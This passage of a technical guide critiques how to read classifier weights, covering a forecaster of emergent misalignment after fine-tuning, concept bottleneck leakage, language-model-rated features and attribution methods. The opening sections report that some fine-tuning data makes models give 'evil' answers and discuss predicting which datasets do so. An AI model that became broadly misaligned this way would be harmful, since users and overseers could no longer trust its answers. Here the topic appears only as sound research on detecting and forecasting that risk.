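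But the classifier predicts about equally well with either feature removed, so we can't use its weights to distinguish the two explanations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence against the persona theory. Li, Dai and colleagues compared how the original model represents the training data and the test prompts. The closer a prompt was to the centre of the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no general misalignment direction that transferred between fine-tuned models. Testing the theories with a classifier like Chen and colleagues' would require datasets in which specific and broad pushes vary separately.

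### How certain the weight on the prior rate is

The weight of −0.19 would have a p-value of 0.003 if the 2,336 training cases were independent, but they come from only 20 datasets, and cases from one dataset share the same text and GPT-5 report. Clustered standard errors allow for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as a sliding scale from counting each group as one observation, when the results within it are perfectly correlated, to the usual standard error, when they are uncorrelated.

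Grouping by dataset raises the p-value to 0.086, which implies that the standard error grows by a factor of about 1.7 and the variance by a factor of 3. Even a weak correlation could do this. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for the growth in variance when all groups are the same size:

1 + (M − 1)ρ

where M is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation, within a group, between the cases' influences on the estimate. With about 117 cases per dataset, a ρ of just 0.017 triples the variance.

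The grouped p-values may still be too low. MacKinnon and colleagues say that in linear regression, the most common method can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in very favourable cases, but otherwise tends to produce significant results too often. They expect it to do worse in non-linear models such as logistic regression. This also makes the p-value of 0.031 for coherence doubtful.

Grouping by dataset may not be enough for the prior rate. This feature depends on the model and the failure mode, so the same value recurs in every dataset on which a model was fine-tuned. If some models are more easily corrupted than others for reasons the classifier doesn't measure, the errors will also be correlated within each of the 12 models. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a way to group by two variables at once, which would suit this problem better. The data are compatible with a true weight of zero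 for this feature.

### Why its sign is negative

Across all the training cases, a higher prior rate goes with more emergence, because some failure modes both start at higher rates and emerge more often. The base rate already accounts for this difference between failure modes. Within a single failure mode, the cases that emerged tend to have started slightly lower, and the classifier's weight on the prior rate reflects this pattern.

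Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to the way they score emergence. The label depends on the rise from the prior rate, so a higher prior rate leaves a smaller rise for the same final rate. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, explain how strong this effect can be. If two measurements are independent and equally variable, the first still has a correlation of −1/√2, or about −0.71, with the change between them. In many trials of blood pressure drugs, pressure fell most in patients with the highest initial readings, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for those patients. The association disappeared under more appropriate analysis.

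This explanation probably accounts for only part of the weight on the prior rate. The label requires a rise that is statistically significant and exceeds the model's average rise after harmless fine-tuning by a margin. Both rises are measured from the same prior rate, so it cancels out of the second requirement, and the mechanical effect can come only from the significance test. Models with higher prior rates may also vary more after harmless fine-tuning, which would widen the margin they have to exceed. Neither explanation would mean that a model that already misbehaves is safer to fine-tune.

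### What the small weight leaves out

For a given dataset and failure mode, the prior rate is the only feature that differs between models. If one model's prior rate is two standard deviations above another's, their logits differ by 0.38, the difference between forecasts of 50% and 41%. The classifier therefore hardly distinguishes between models, as the small weight suggests. Chen and colleagues likewise describe the classifier as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

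The models themselves still differ appreciably. When Chen and colleagues divided up the variation in training outcomes, differences between models accounted for up to 19%, compared with up to 33% for datasets and 8% for failure modes. The remaining 40% came from noise and from particular models reacting differently to particular datasets. The weight also covers only one aspect of a model's initial state, the prior rate, so other aspects may still matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activations that test prompts produced before fine-tuning to predict detailed alignment scores after it.

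The prior rate may be more useful than you would guess from its weight. Removing it lowered the test AUROC by 0.015, while removing coherence or spillover alone did not lower it. Within a failure mode, the base rate and prior rate together reached an AUROC of 0.700, which came entirely from the prior rate because the base rate is constant there. But this evidence comes from only five models, each fine-tuned on a different selection of the nine test datasets, so the prior rate could be acting partly as a label for the model and datasets a case involves.

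### Comparison with trees and a neural network

Statistical tests rejected a straight-line relationship with the logit for coherence, spillover and the prior rate, but not for the base rate. The weights on the first three features describe the classifier exactly, but they only approximate curved relationships in the data. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried random forests, several kinds of gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and a small neural network.

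| Evaluation | Logistic regression | Flexible models |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set: same weaker models, new datasets | 0.92 | Up to 0.95 |
| Each training model left out in turn | 0.80 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Test set: stronger models, new datasets | 0.79 | 0.74–0.77 |

The numbers are AUROCs. Chen and colleagues chose logistic regression because it ranked first when they held out one training model at a time, so the choice did not depend on the test set. They argue that flexible classifiers overfit the range of capabilities seen in training and extrapolate poorly to stronger models.

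That may be right, but the evidence is modest. The middle row is almost a tie, and the test-set gap of 0.02 to 0.05 is not large next to a standard error of about 0.027. The classifier also has no feature for capability, so a more flexible classifier could overfit to the weaker models only indirectly. The validation set contains just three datasets, so differences between datasets could explain some of the change in ranking. The results do show that Chen and colleagues gave up little or no accuracy on stronger models by choosing a classifier with readable weights.

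The exact weights seem to matter more for the probabilities than for the ranking. Chen and colleagues gave the same four feature values to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, and its forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.785. The final classifier, retrained with the validation data included, reached 0.801. Language models that judged the datasets without these features scored between 0.48 and 0.65. But GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were much less accurate than the classifier's, with an average squared error of 0.206 compared with 0.134. Always answering 50% would give 0.25.

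## Whether a feature measures what its name says

The misalignment forecaster has a weight of −0.50 on "coherence", which is an average of scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weight is no evidence that this average measures how deliberately the data push a model toward a failure mode. Likewise, the coefficient on any named feature is no evidence that the feature measures what its name says. If a column called "black wings" actually records whether a photo has a dark background, a coefficient of +2 on it still describes the classifier correctly, but it is false that black wings raise the score.

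### From a photo to a coefficient

Concept bottleneck models show where a feature's name can fail to match what it measures. Suppose one of these models identifies bird species. An image network first turns a photo into activations, typically several hundred numbers or more. A concept encoder then turns the activations into one score per concept, such as 0.9 for "black wings". For each species, a linear head multiplies each score by a coefficient and adds the products.

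Whether a feature matches its name depends on the encoder, which produces the scores that the head's coefficients weight. Developers train the encoder on examples labelled for each concept. These labels can come from people, another dataset, or a vision-language model that rates how well an image matches a phrase. The labels may be wrong, or the encoder may predict them from something in the photo other than the concept. Developers also often train the encoder and the head together, which favors scores that help predict the species, whether or not they match the concept.

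### When two linear steps make one

If the encoder is linear, it multiplies the activations a by a matrix W_c to get the concept scores. The head then multiplies the scores by a second matrix, W_f. The logits are

z = W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a

so the whole calculation is one linear classifier on the activations. Take two activations, and let the "black wings" score be a₁ + a₂ and the "yellow belly" score a₁ − a₂. If a species has coefficients of 3 and −1 on these scores, its logit is 2a₁ + 4a₂. A model with the concepts "jurisprudence" = a₁ and "handle" = a₂, and coefficients of 2 and 4, would give the same logit for every photo.

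Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that several influential designs have this structure. They replaced the concepts with random strings of letters such as "hboxpfschan" and, in another test, with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. The linear models still reached more than 85% accuracy on photos from 100 classes, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier applied directly to the activations. For one photo, the top concepts were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

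To fix this, they put a non-linear layer inside the encoder. Accuracy with random strings then fell by about 25 percentage points. The same model reached about 85% with suitable concepts, so it must still have reached about 60% with random strings, while guessing would give 1%. The non-linear layer makes accuracy depend more on the choice of concepts, but good accuracy still doesn't show that the names are right.

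Feature names can also be accurate when the encoder is linear. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) trained linear concept detectors with correct labels on the same kind of images as the final task, and the detectors were almost always right. The coefficient on such a detector's score means what it appears to mean, even though the model as a whole is one linear classifier.

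Schmalwasser and colleagues also tried encoders made of random numbers, so that each "concept" was a random mixture of activations. As they added more mixtures, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with real concept lists did only slightly better than random ones of the same size. This is because enough mixtures determine the original activations, just as two equations can determine two unknowns. If the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random linear mixtures are generally enough.

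Developers can check a concept list before training. Tapli and colleagues used a vision-language model to score how well each image matches each concept, then calculated the entropy of the 100 best matches. Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread, and its maximum here is 4.61, when all 100 match equally well. For the 100-class photos, suitable concepts scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller for bird photos, where attributes chosen by people scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. The check can reveal an absurd concept list, but it doesn't test whether the "black wings" score depends on the bird having black wings.

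### Correct scores that contain something else

Even an accurate concept score can leak other information about the label. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. The coefficient on "tumour grade" would then partly reflect whether the cancer has spread, and a doctor who corrected the grade could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

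This can happen without any mistake about a concept. In an invented example, half the birds of each species have black wings, and those same birds have dark plumage.

| Bird | "Black wings" score | "Dark plumage" score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, dark | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Species A, pale | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Species B, dark | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Species B, pale | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

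Both scores are above 0.5 for every dark bird and below it for every pale one, so both concepts are predicted with 100% accuracy. A head with coefficients of +100 and −100 and an intercept of −5 gives species A a logit of +5 and species B a logit of −5. Neither concept distinguishes the species. The head separates them by subtracting one score from the other, which isolates a difference of 0.1. A reader looking at the coefficients would wrongly conclude that black wings indicate A and dark plumage indicates B.

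Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept, they calculate

leakage = I(score, label) / H(label) − I(true concept, label) / H(label)

where H is the uncertainty about the label to begin with, and negative results count as zero. The "black wings" score in the table has the maximum leakage of 1, because the score reveals the species completely while true wing colour reveals nothing about it. A similar measure covers information about other concepts.

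High accuracy on ordinary tests does not show that a feature measures what its name says. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated shapes, and both identified every concept and class correctly, but one was trained with a tenth as much weight on the concept labels. When true concept values replaced the predicted scores, that model's accuracy fell to about 33%, while the other's stayed at 100%.

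Missing concepts make leakage worse. Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts from five datasets and trained models with three levels of weight on the concept labels. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the models leaked more than those with complete lists. The remaining concepts were not enough for the task, since a head trained on their true values reached only 66–84% accuracy, compared with practically 100% for the full lists. (A head too simple for the task can also increase leakage.)

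Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that training encourages each score to contain information about its concept but doesn't penalise any other information in the score. They added such a penalty and measured how much accuracy depended on the extra information. On one set of controlled images, where the concepts are only weakly related to the answer, the strongest penalty cut accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%. Most of the original model's success therefore came from information unrelated to its named concepts.

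Accuracy fell much less on more realistic tasks, from 77.6% to 73.5% for bird species and from 91.1% to 88.7% for animals. The penalty removed only part of the extra information in these cases, so the figures may understate how much the models relied on it. Even so, leakage probably matters less when the named concepts already describe the classes well.

### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should not try to eliminate leakage, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the model that represents each concept. People can then correct a concept without disturbing the rest.

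The main test used bird photos with only 22 concepts. A model with minimal leakage, whose head learned from true concept values, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A leaky model with 500 unnamed activations alongside its 22 concept scores identified 73.3%. Its training also penalized errors it made when true concept values replaced the predicted ones, which encourages the head to use the concept scores.

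Both heads were linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their weights directly. For each species, the test counted the inputs that were among the five top-weighted in both heads.

| Model compared with the non-leaky one | Average overlap, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Non-leaky model with a different random seed | 4.45 |
| Leaky model with the extra penalty | 4.31 |
| Leaky model without the extra penalty | 2.01 |

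Choosing five of the leaky model's 522 inputs at random would give an overlap of about 0.05. The pattern also held for most other cutoffs, until the lists became so long that even random choices overlapped heavily.

This is good evidence that the well-trained leaky model gave its largest weights to mostly the same concepts as the non-leaky one, but weaker evidence that those weights explain the leaky model's decisions, because the overlap ignores the size of the weights and everything below the cutoff. The gain of 26 percentage points must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, yet the unnamed activations rarely appear among the top five. They probably act through many small weights, much like the features in Wong and colleagues' dense sentiment classifier.

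Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. The first point is fair, but the second seems to confuse the classifier's predictions with the true labels. If a head receives only concept scores that contain no other information, those scores fully explain its output, even when it is wrong, but they don't fully explain the bird's actual species.

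The location of the extra information also matters. In the cancer example, it is inside the score for tumour grade, so the name is misleading. In the bird model, much of it can be in the 500 unnamed activations, so the concept names may be accurate while the list of reasons is incomplete. Adding up the contributions of the unnamed activations would show how much is missing from the explanation of a particular decision.

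### Swapping one detector for another

If "red" has the same meaning in two models, the concept detector of one should work with the head of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five models from different random seeds to sort simple drawings into five classes using ten concepts, such as colours and shapes, and paired each model's detector with the heads of the other four.

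| Weight on concept labels in training | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another head | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy and, for yes/no concepts, about 50% agreement. In the bottom row, a coefficient on "red" therefore applies to a feature that has almost nothing to do with red, although the model itself is nearly perfect. In the middle row, training each detector with five heads at once raised post-swap accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%, which is still poor.

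On real bird photos, with full weight on the concept labels, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. In a separate test, the detectors recognised each of the 112 concepts better than chance.

Individual scores could still be unreliable. The model misidentified one photo of a groove-billed ani as a shiny cowbird, another dark bird. For this photo, the five detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that the bird had grey legs, so the contribution of "grey legs" to the decision could change by nearly the whole coefficient depending on the random seed.

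The swap test cannot find mistakes that all the detectors share. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background, where a detector might learn the background instead of the wings. Every detector trained on those photos could make the same mistake, and they would still be interchangeable.

The bird dataset may encourage such mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that its usual version gives all birds of a species the same concept labels. A detector can therefore get "grey legs" right by recognising the species from its head, even if the legs are hidden. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concept scores depend on the relevant part of the image and found that this dependence was consistently weak, even in models with high accuracy on both concepts and classes.

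### When nobody has labelled the concepts

Many developers add a concept bottleneck to an existing network without concept labels for their own images. They borrow labels from another dataset or have a vision-language model produce them. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied both approaches with synthetic images in which each object's true concepts (its shape, colour and texture) were known.

Two heads used the same concept scores. One was trained on them in the normal way, and the other was a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

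| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector guided by text | 85% | 100% | 4% |

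The trained heads were almost perfect in every case because their coefficients adapted to whatever the scores measured. With Grounding DINO's labels, the trained head had familiar concept names and 100% accuracy, although the scores were nearly useless when interpreted by those names. The 85% concept accuracy also overstates how well Grounding DINO detected concepts. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a detector can often be right by predicting "absent", and Grounding DINO was poor at recognising concepts that were present.

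Random labelling errors did little damage because they largely averaged out in training, but they can still change the size of a coefficient. If 25% of labels are wrong at random, the average label is 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent. An encoder that learns these averages produces scores half as far apart as it would with correct labels, so the head needs a coefficient twice as large to have the same effect.

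Systematic errors are worse. If a vision-language model labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water, the encoder learns to detect water under the name "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues show mathematically that label errors leave the encoder's best solution unchanged if they are uncorrelated with the network's activations, and they propose measuring that correlation. But the correlation alone is a poor way to choose a labeller, because the number of errors also matters. Grounding DINO was slightly better than CLIP by this measure, although its scores did far worse with the fixed rule.

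### Features rated by language models

When a language model rates the features, its answers often go straight into the classifier. In Butler and colleagues' credit model, for instance, the regression used Claude Haiku's yes-or-no judgements directly. With no encoder to average out mistakes, random errors in the judgements make the coefficients smaller.

Suppose a flag really raises the company's risk score by 1, and a linear model has to estimate this from a language model's ratings. If the ratings' errors are unrelated to risk, the flag's coefficient when it is the only feature is

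P(flag present, if rated "yes") − P(flag present, if rated "no")

If half of all messages have the flag and the language model misjudges 10% of messages at random, this is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The coefficient shrinks much more when the flag is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages have the flag, and the language model marks 90 of them but also marks 495 (5%) of the others. Only 15% of the marked messages have the flag, and the coefficient falls to about 0.15. A coefficient this small would reflect the language model's errors more than the flag's effect.

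Errors in one feature also change the coefficients of others. In an earlier example, mentions of a pathogen had a standardised coefficient of 0.50 and mentions of a disease had 0. Suppose half of the messages mention a pathogen, and the language model mislabels a random 10% of the messages on this feature. The pathogen feature's correlation with the score falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and its correlation with disease mentions falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Both coefficients are then 0.24. Disease mentions appear as important as pathogen mentions only because they help to make up for the language model's mistakes.

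Feature definitions can also overlap. "Asks for step-by-step instructions" and "requests a procedure" would often apply to the same sentence, so the two features would split a coefficient between them. A language model might also rate by overall impression. If it tends to answer "yes" to every question about a message that seems dangerous, each feature partly measures the same general judgement. The coefficient on "mentions a pathogen" would then partly reflect the language model's assessment of risk, which is a form of leakage.

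Averaging repeated ratings reduces only errors that differ from one rating to the next. If the errors in Gemini's five coherence scores were independent, averaging the scores would cut the error variance to a fifth. But an error in the GPT-5 report that Gemini read could affect all five. The spillover feature is also biased upward, because it is the highest of a dataset's 16 averaged coherence scores, and the highest tends to be one that Gemini overestimated. If all 16 true values were equal and each average had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, spillover would be about 9 points too high on average.

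A developer can check for these problems by having people mark whether the feature is present in a sample of examples. The developer should calculate error rates separately for examples with and without the feature, since overall accuracy can be 95% despite the failure on rare flags described above. The developer can also check whether the errors are related to the label, since a relationship would suggest leakage.

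Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez plan to extend their work to labels generated by language models, and the swap test would be easy to adapt. A second language model could rate the same examples using the same definitions, and the developer could feed its ratings to the classifier without retraining it. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the two models apply the definitions differently, and that the coefficients fit only the way the first model applies them. If accuracy stayed the same, both models could still be misapplying the definitions in the same way, so the developer would need some human labels in either case.

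## Neural heads over the same features

A neural head mixes the named features in a hidden layer, so it can represent combinations of them, such as two features that make a message risky only when they occur together. But the reader loses the list of coefficients that a linear head provides.

### Why no weight belongs to a feature

In the most common design, each hidden unit adds up weighted features and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The logit is a weighted sum of these outputs. Suppose the company's head has two features, pathogen mentions (x₁) and requests for step-by-step instructions (x₂), and two hidden units:

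h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

z = −2 + 8h₁ − 2h₂

The first unit is active only if a message has both features. The second is active only if the message mentions a pathogen without asking for instructions.

| Message | h₁ | h₂ | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Pathogen only | 0 | 0.5 | −3 | 5% |
| Instructions only | 0 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
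| Both | 0.5 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

Mentioning a pathogen raises the logit by 4 if the message asks for instructions and lowers it by 1 if it doesn't. The pathogen feature has a weight of +1 into each hidden unit, which matches neither effect. The units have output weights of 8 and −2, so multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives 6, which also matches neither effect.

Even the sizes of the weights are arbitrary. Doubling every number inside h₁ and halving its output weight from 8 to 4 leaves all four logits unchanged. So a large weight from a feature into a hidden unit doesn't show that the feature matters.

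Near any input, the head behaves like a linear classifier, because the active units are linear and the inactive ones output zero. A feature's slope is the sum, over the active units, of the feature's weight into each unit times that unit's output weight. The slope for pathogen mentions is 8 in a message with both features, −2 in a message with only a pathogen mention, and 0 in the other two cases. A head with 16 hidden units has up to 65,536 combinations of active units, each with its own set of slopes, though many may never occur.

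### What replaces the coefficients

Developers usually explain neural heads with attribution methods. The table shows the results of several such methods for the message with both features, compared with a message that has neither. The two messages' logits differ by 4.

| Method | Pathogen | Instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope at the message) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 4 | 5 | 9 |
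| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SHAP | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

For a linear score, all four rows would be the same because each method would return the coefficient. The slope would be constant, and switching a feature on would have the same effect whether or not the other was present.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the first message to the second, with both features rising together. The first hidden unit becomes active three quarters of the way along, and a slope of 8 over the last quarter gives each feature an attribution of 2. The second unit never becomes active on this line, so the result doesn't reflect how the head responds to a pathogen mention alone. The calculation also relies on impossible messages, such as one with 0.8 of a pathogen mention.

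SHAP switches the features on one at a time and averages over both orders. A pathogen mention changes the logit by −1 if it comes first and by +4 if it comes second, for an average of +1.5. A request for instructions changes it by 0 if it comes first and by +5 if it comes second, for an average of +2.5.

On yes/no features, this head computes exactly the same logits as

z = −2 − x₁ + 5x₁x₂

The product x₁x₂ is 1 only when both features are present, so its coefficient of 5 applies to the pair. SHAP assigns half of it to each feature. Integrated gradients divides the total differently, and nothing in the head determines which division is right. Listing the pair's effect separately avoids having to choose between them.

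SHAP values also depend on what the message is compared with. If 10% of messages mention a pathogen, 20% ask for instructions, and the two are independent, comparing with the average message gives SHAP values of 1.8 and 2.2 instead of 1.5 and 2.5.

### Attribution and suppressors

Stefan Haufe and colleagues have repeatedly tested whether attribution methods avoid the misleading weights that linear classifiers give to suppressors. They started with linear classifiers, where the right answer is easiest to establish.

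*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* generated 100 datasets at each of several noise levels, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes appeared only in the left half of the image, while a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. Pixels in the upper right therefore had no relation to the class, but a classifier could use them to cancel the distractor in the upper left.

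AUROC measured how well each method ranked the signal pixels above the others. LIME and permutation importance scored around 0.6, little better than chance, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. LIME fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs near one input, and permutation importance measures how much worse predictions become after shuffling a feature. SHAP did moderately well. Methods that used the covariance between pixels and the classifier's output, like the filter-to-pattern conversion, came close to 1.

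For single images, the paper also compared methods designed for neural networks. The plain gradient, which for a linear classifier is just its weights, did at least as well as all the more elaborate methods except the pattern-based ones. But the pattern-based maps barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain and mostly reflected the training data as a whole.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* works out the reasons mathematically. It derives the best linear classifier for two features, an informative one that contains signal and noise, and a suppressor that contains only noise correlated with the noise in the first. With a noise correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the classifier's weights are 0.70 on the informative feature and −0.71 on the suppressor. The paper then derives what each XAI method would output.

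| Method | What it measures | Importance of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Slope of the score | Not zero |
| SHAP, integrated gradients | Share of one score | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Extra error after shuffling the feature | Not zero |
| Partial dependence | Average score after setting the feature to a given value in every example | Not zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that would flip the decision | Not zero |
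| M-plot | Average score among examples that already have a given value | Zero |
| FIRM | How much that average varies | Zero |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the score | Zero |

(The paper's formula for integrated gradients wrongly includes squared feature values, but the correct result is also not zero for a suppressor unless its value equals the baseline.)

The three methods at the bottom relate the score to one feature while the other features vary as they normally do. In the earlier example, a classifier corrects blood pressure for age. Older people have higher blood pressure, but the correction cancels this out, so the average score is the same at every age. The other methods change age while holding blood pressure fixed, or at least include that comparison.

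Taking correlations into account is not enough by itself. One version of SHAP does this by estimating the expected score from the features revealed so far. If age is revealed first, the expected score doesn't change, so age gets no credit. But if age is revealed after blood pressure, it changes how alarming the reading is, so it gets some credit. SHAP averages the two orders, so age still gets some importance.

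As with coefficients, whether this is an error depends on whether the question is about the classifier or the data. The three methods that assign zero importance to age can also assign importance to a feature the classifier does not use, as the pattern did for disease mentions.

The ambiguity matters most when someone acts on an explanation. A counterfactual explanation for the blood-pressure classifier would propose changing the patient's age as well as their blood pressure. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of an attribution method highlighting a watermark in an image. The model may have learned to use the watermark as a shortcut to the label, or the watermark may be a nuisance unrelated to the label. A developer would respond differently to these two cases, but attribution alone cannot distinguish them.

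### Suppressors in non-linear models

Neural networks can use suppressors in more complicated ways. In image classification, for example, Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the target could act as suppressors. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen give an example with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The features are

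x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

and the label is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its slope with respect to the suppressor x₃ works out to s₁ − s₂. If the signals are 2 and 1, the slope is +1, and if they are 1 and 2, it is −1, although both inputs have the same score. A linear classifier would at least have given the suppressor a single sign.

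The example is also a problem for the definition behind the 2021 benchmark, under which a feature is important only if it is related to the label by itself. Neither x₁ nor x₂ meets this condition, because the sign of one signal carries no information about the label without the other. M-plots, FIRM and the pattern would assign zero to all three features.

Gjølbye and colleagues therefore apply the pattern conversion locally. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one input, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output across training examples near that input. In their example this gives the suppressor zero importance, but the proof uses covariances from the whole dataset. If the neighbourhood is very small and gives equal weight to all directions, the features hardly vary together, and the method returns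 nearly the original slopes, including the suppressor's.

They tested PatternLocal on neural networks that recognised simple shapes in 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in most of the non-linear tests. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, it did no better than simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the network at all. On brain scans with artificial lesions, where edges are less clear, the filters failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's.

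These results show what the methods can do under favourable conditions. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to match the known correct answer on validation images, which is not available in real problems. PatternLocal also needs enough similar training examples, preferably aligned so that the same pixel represents roughly the same thing in each.

### What a neural head buys

Neural heads would be worth the loss of readable coefficients if they were much more accurate. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares neural and linear heads in a system that turns a language model's judgement into a small classifier. The language model lists yes-or-no factors for a decision, such as "stable employment" for a loan. It then rates the likelihood of an outcome for up to 256 combinations of these factors, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A logistic regression learns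 from these ratings, so its coefficients describe how the language model combines the factors, not how often real borrowers repay.

This regression has a coefficient for every factor and another for every pair. He and colleagues compared it with a neural head that had 16 hidden units. They also reported the system's accuracy without the pairwise terms. These are the results with Qwen-3-8B, a small language model:

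| Task | Factors only | Factors and pairs | 16-unit neural head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock movements | 50.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| Credit risk | 58.9% | 60.3% | 61.1% |
| Planning | 80.2% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Average | 63.3% | 66.7% | 67.4% |

The neural head gained 0.7 to 0.8 points over the regression with pairwise terms, and none of the gains was statistically significant. Most of the benefit of modelling combinations came from the pairwise terms, and most of their benefit came from one task. Across all five tasks, dropping these terms lowered performance by 2.5 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one, so the results don't show that a purely linear head is nearly as good as a neural one.

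He and colleagues did not test the neural head with the larger model, where it might also have gained more. They traced errors to different stages of the system and attributed 43% of the larger model's errors to the regression, compared with 27% for a 4-billion-parameter model. They suggest that pairwise terms cannot capture some of the more complex combinations.

He and colleagues kept the regression mainly because people can edit it. To exclude a factor, a user sets its coefficient and pairwise terms to zero, after which changing the factor has no effect on the classifier. This is a weaker argument for the regression than it appears, since deleting all of a factor's connections to the hidden units would exclude it from a neural head just as completely. Readability seems to be the more important advantage. When experts inspected cases that the system had got wrong, their edits corrected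 38% of them, while giving the same feedback to a language model in words corrected 12%. (The test did not include cases that had been right, so it cannot show how many the edits would have spoiled.)

A neural head made more difference with a long list of concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained several kinds of head to identify 200 bird species from 112 human-labelled concepts. They used labels made separately for each photo, because the usual species-level labels would let a head simply look up the answer. With concepts hidden where the annotator had marked them as not visible, the results were:

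| Head | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear | 32.5% |
| Neural, two layers of 256 units | 37.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 36.0% |

Saralajew and colleagues call the improvement marginal. With 5,794 test photos, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gain of 5 points is unlikely to be chance. But the gain is small compared with the gap between these heads and published concept models, which often exceed 70%. The information in the concept scores mattered far more than the type of head. A linear head reached 72% with scores from an ordinary image network trained on the species-level labels, but only 43% when each score could depend only on a small patch of the photo.

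The misalignment forecaster has only four features, and flexible models did not improve its test-set performance. These comparisons suggest trying pairwise terms before a neural head when there are few features, but they cover too few tasks to support a general rule.

### When a linear head hides an interaction

A linear head can arguably make a concept model harder to understand. If the head is too simple for the task and is trained jointly with the concept encoder, the encoder may compensate by changing the concept scores.

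Suppose birds of species A have either black wings or a yellow belly, but never both, and birds of other species have both or neither. No linear head can get all four cases right from the true concepts. But an encoder could learn these scores:

| Black wings | Yellow belly | Scores | Sum of scores | Species A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.9 and 0.4 | 1.3 | Yes |
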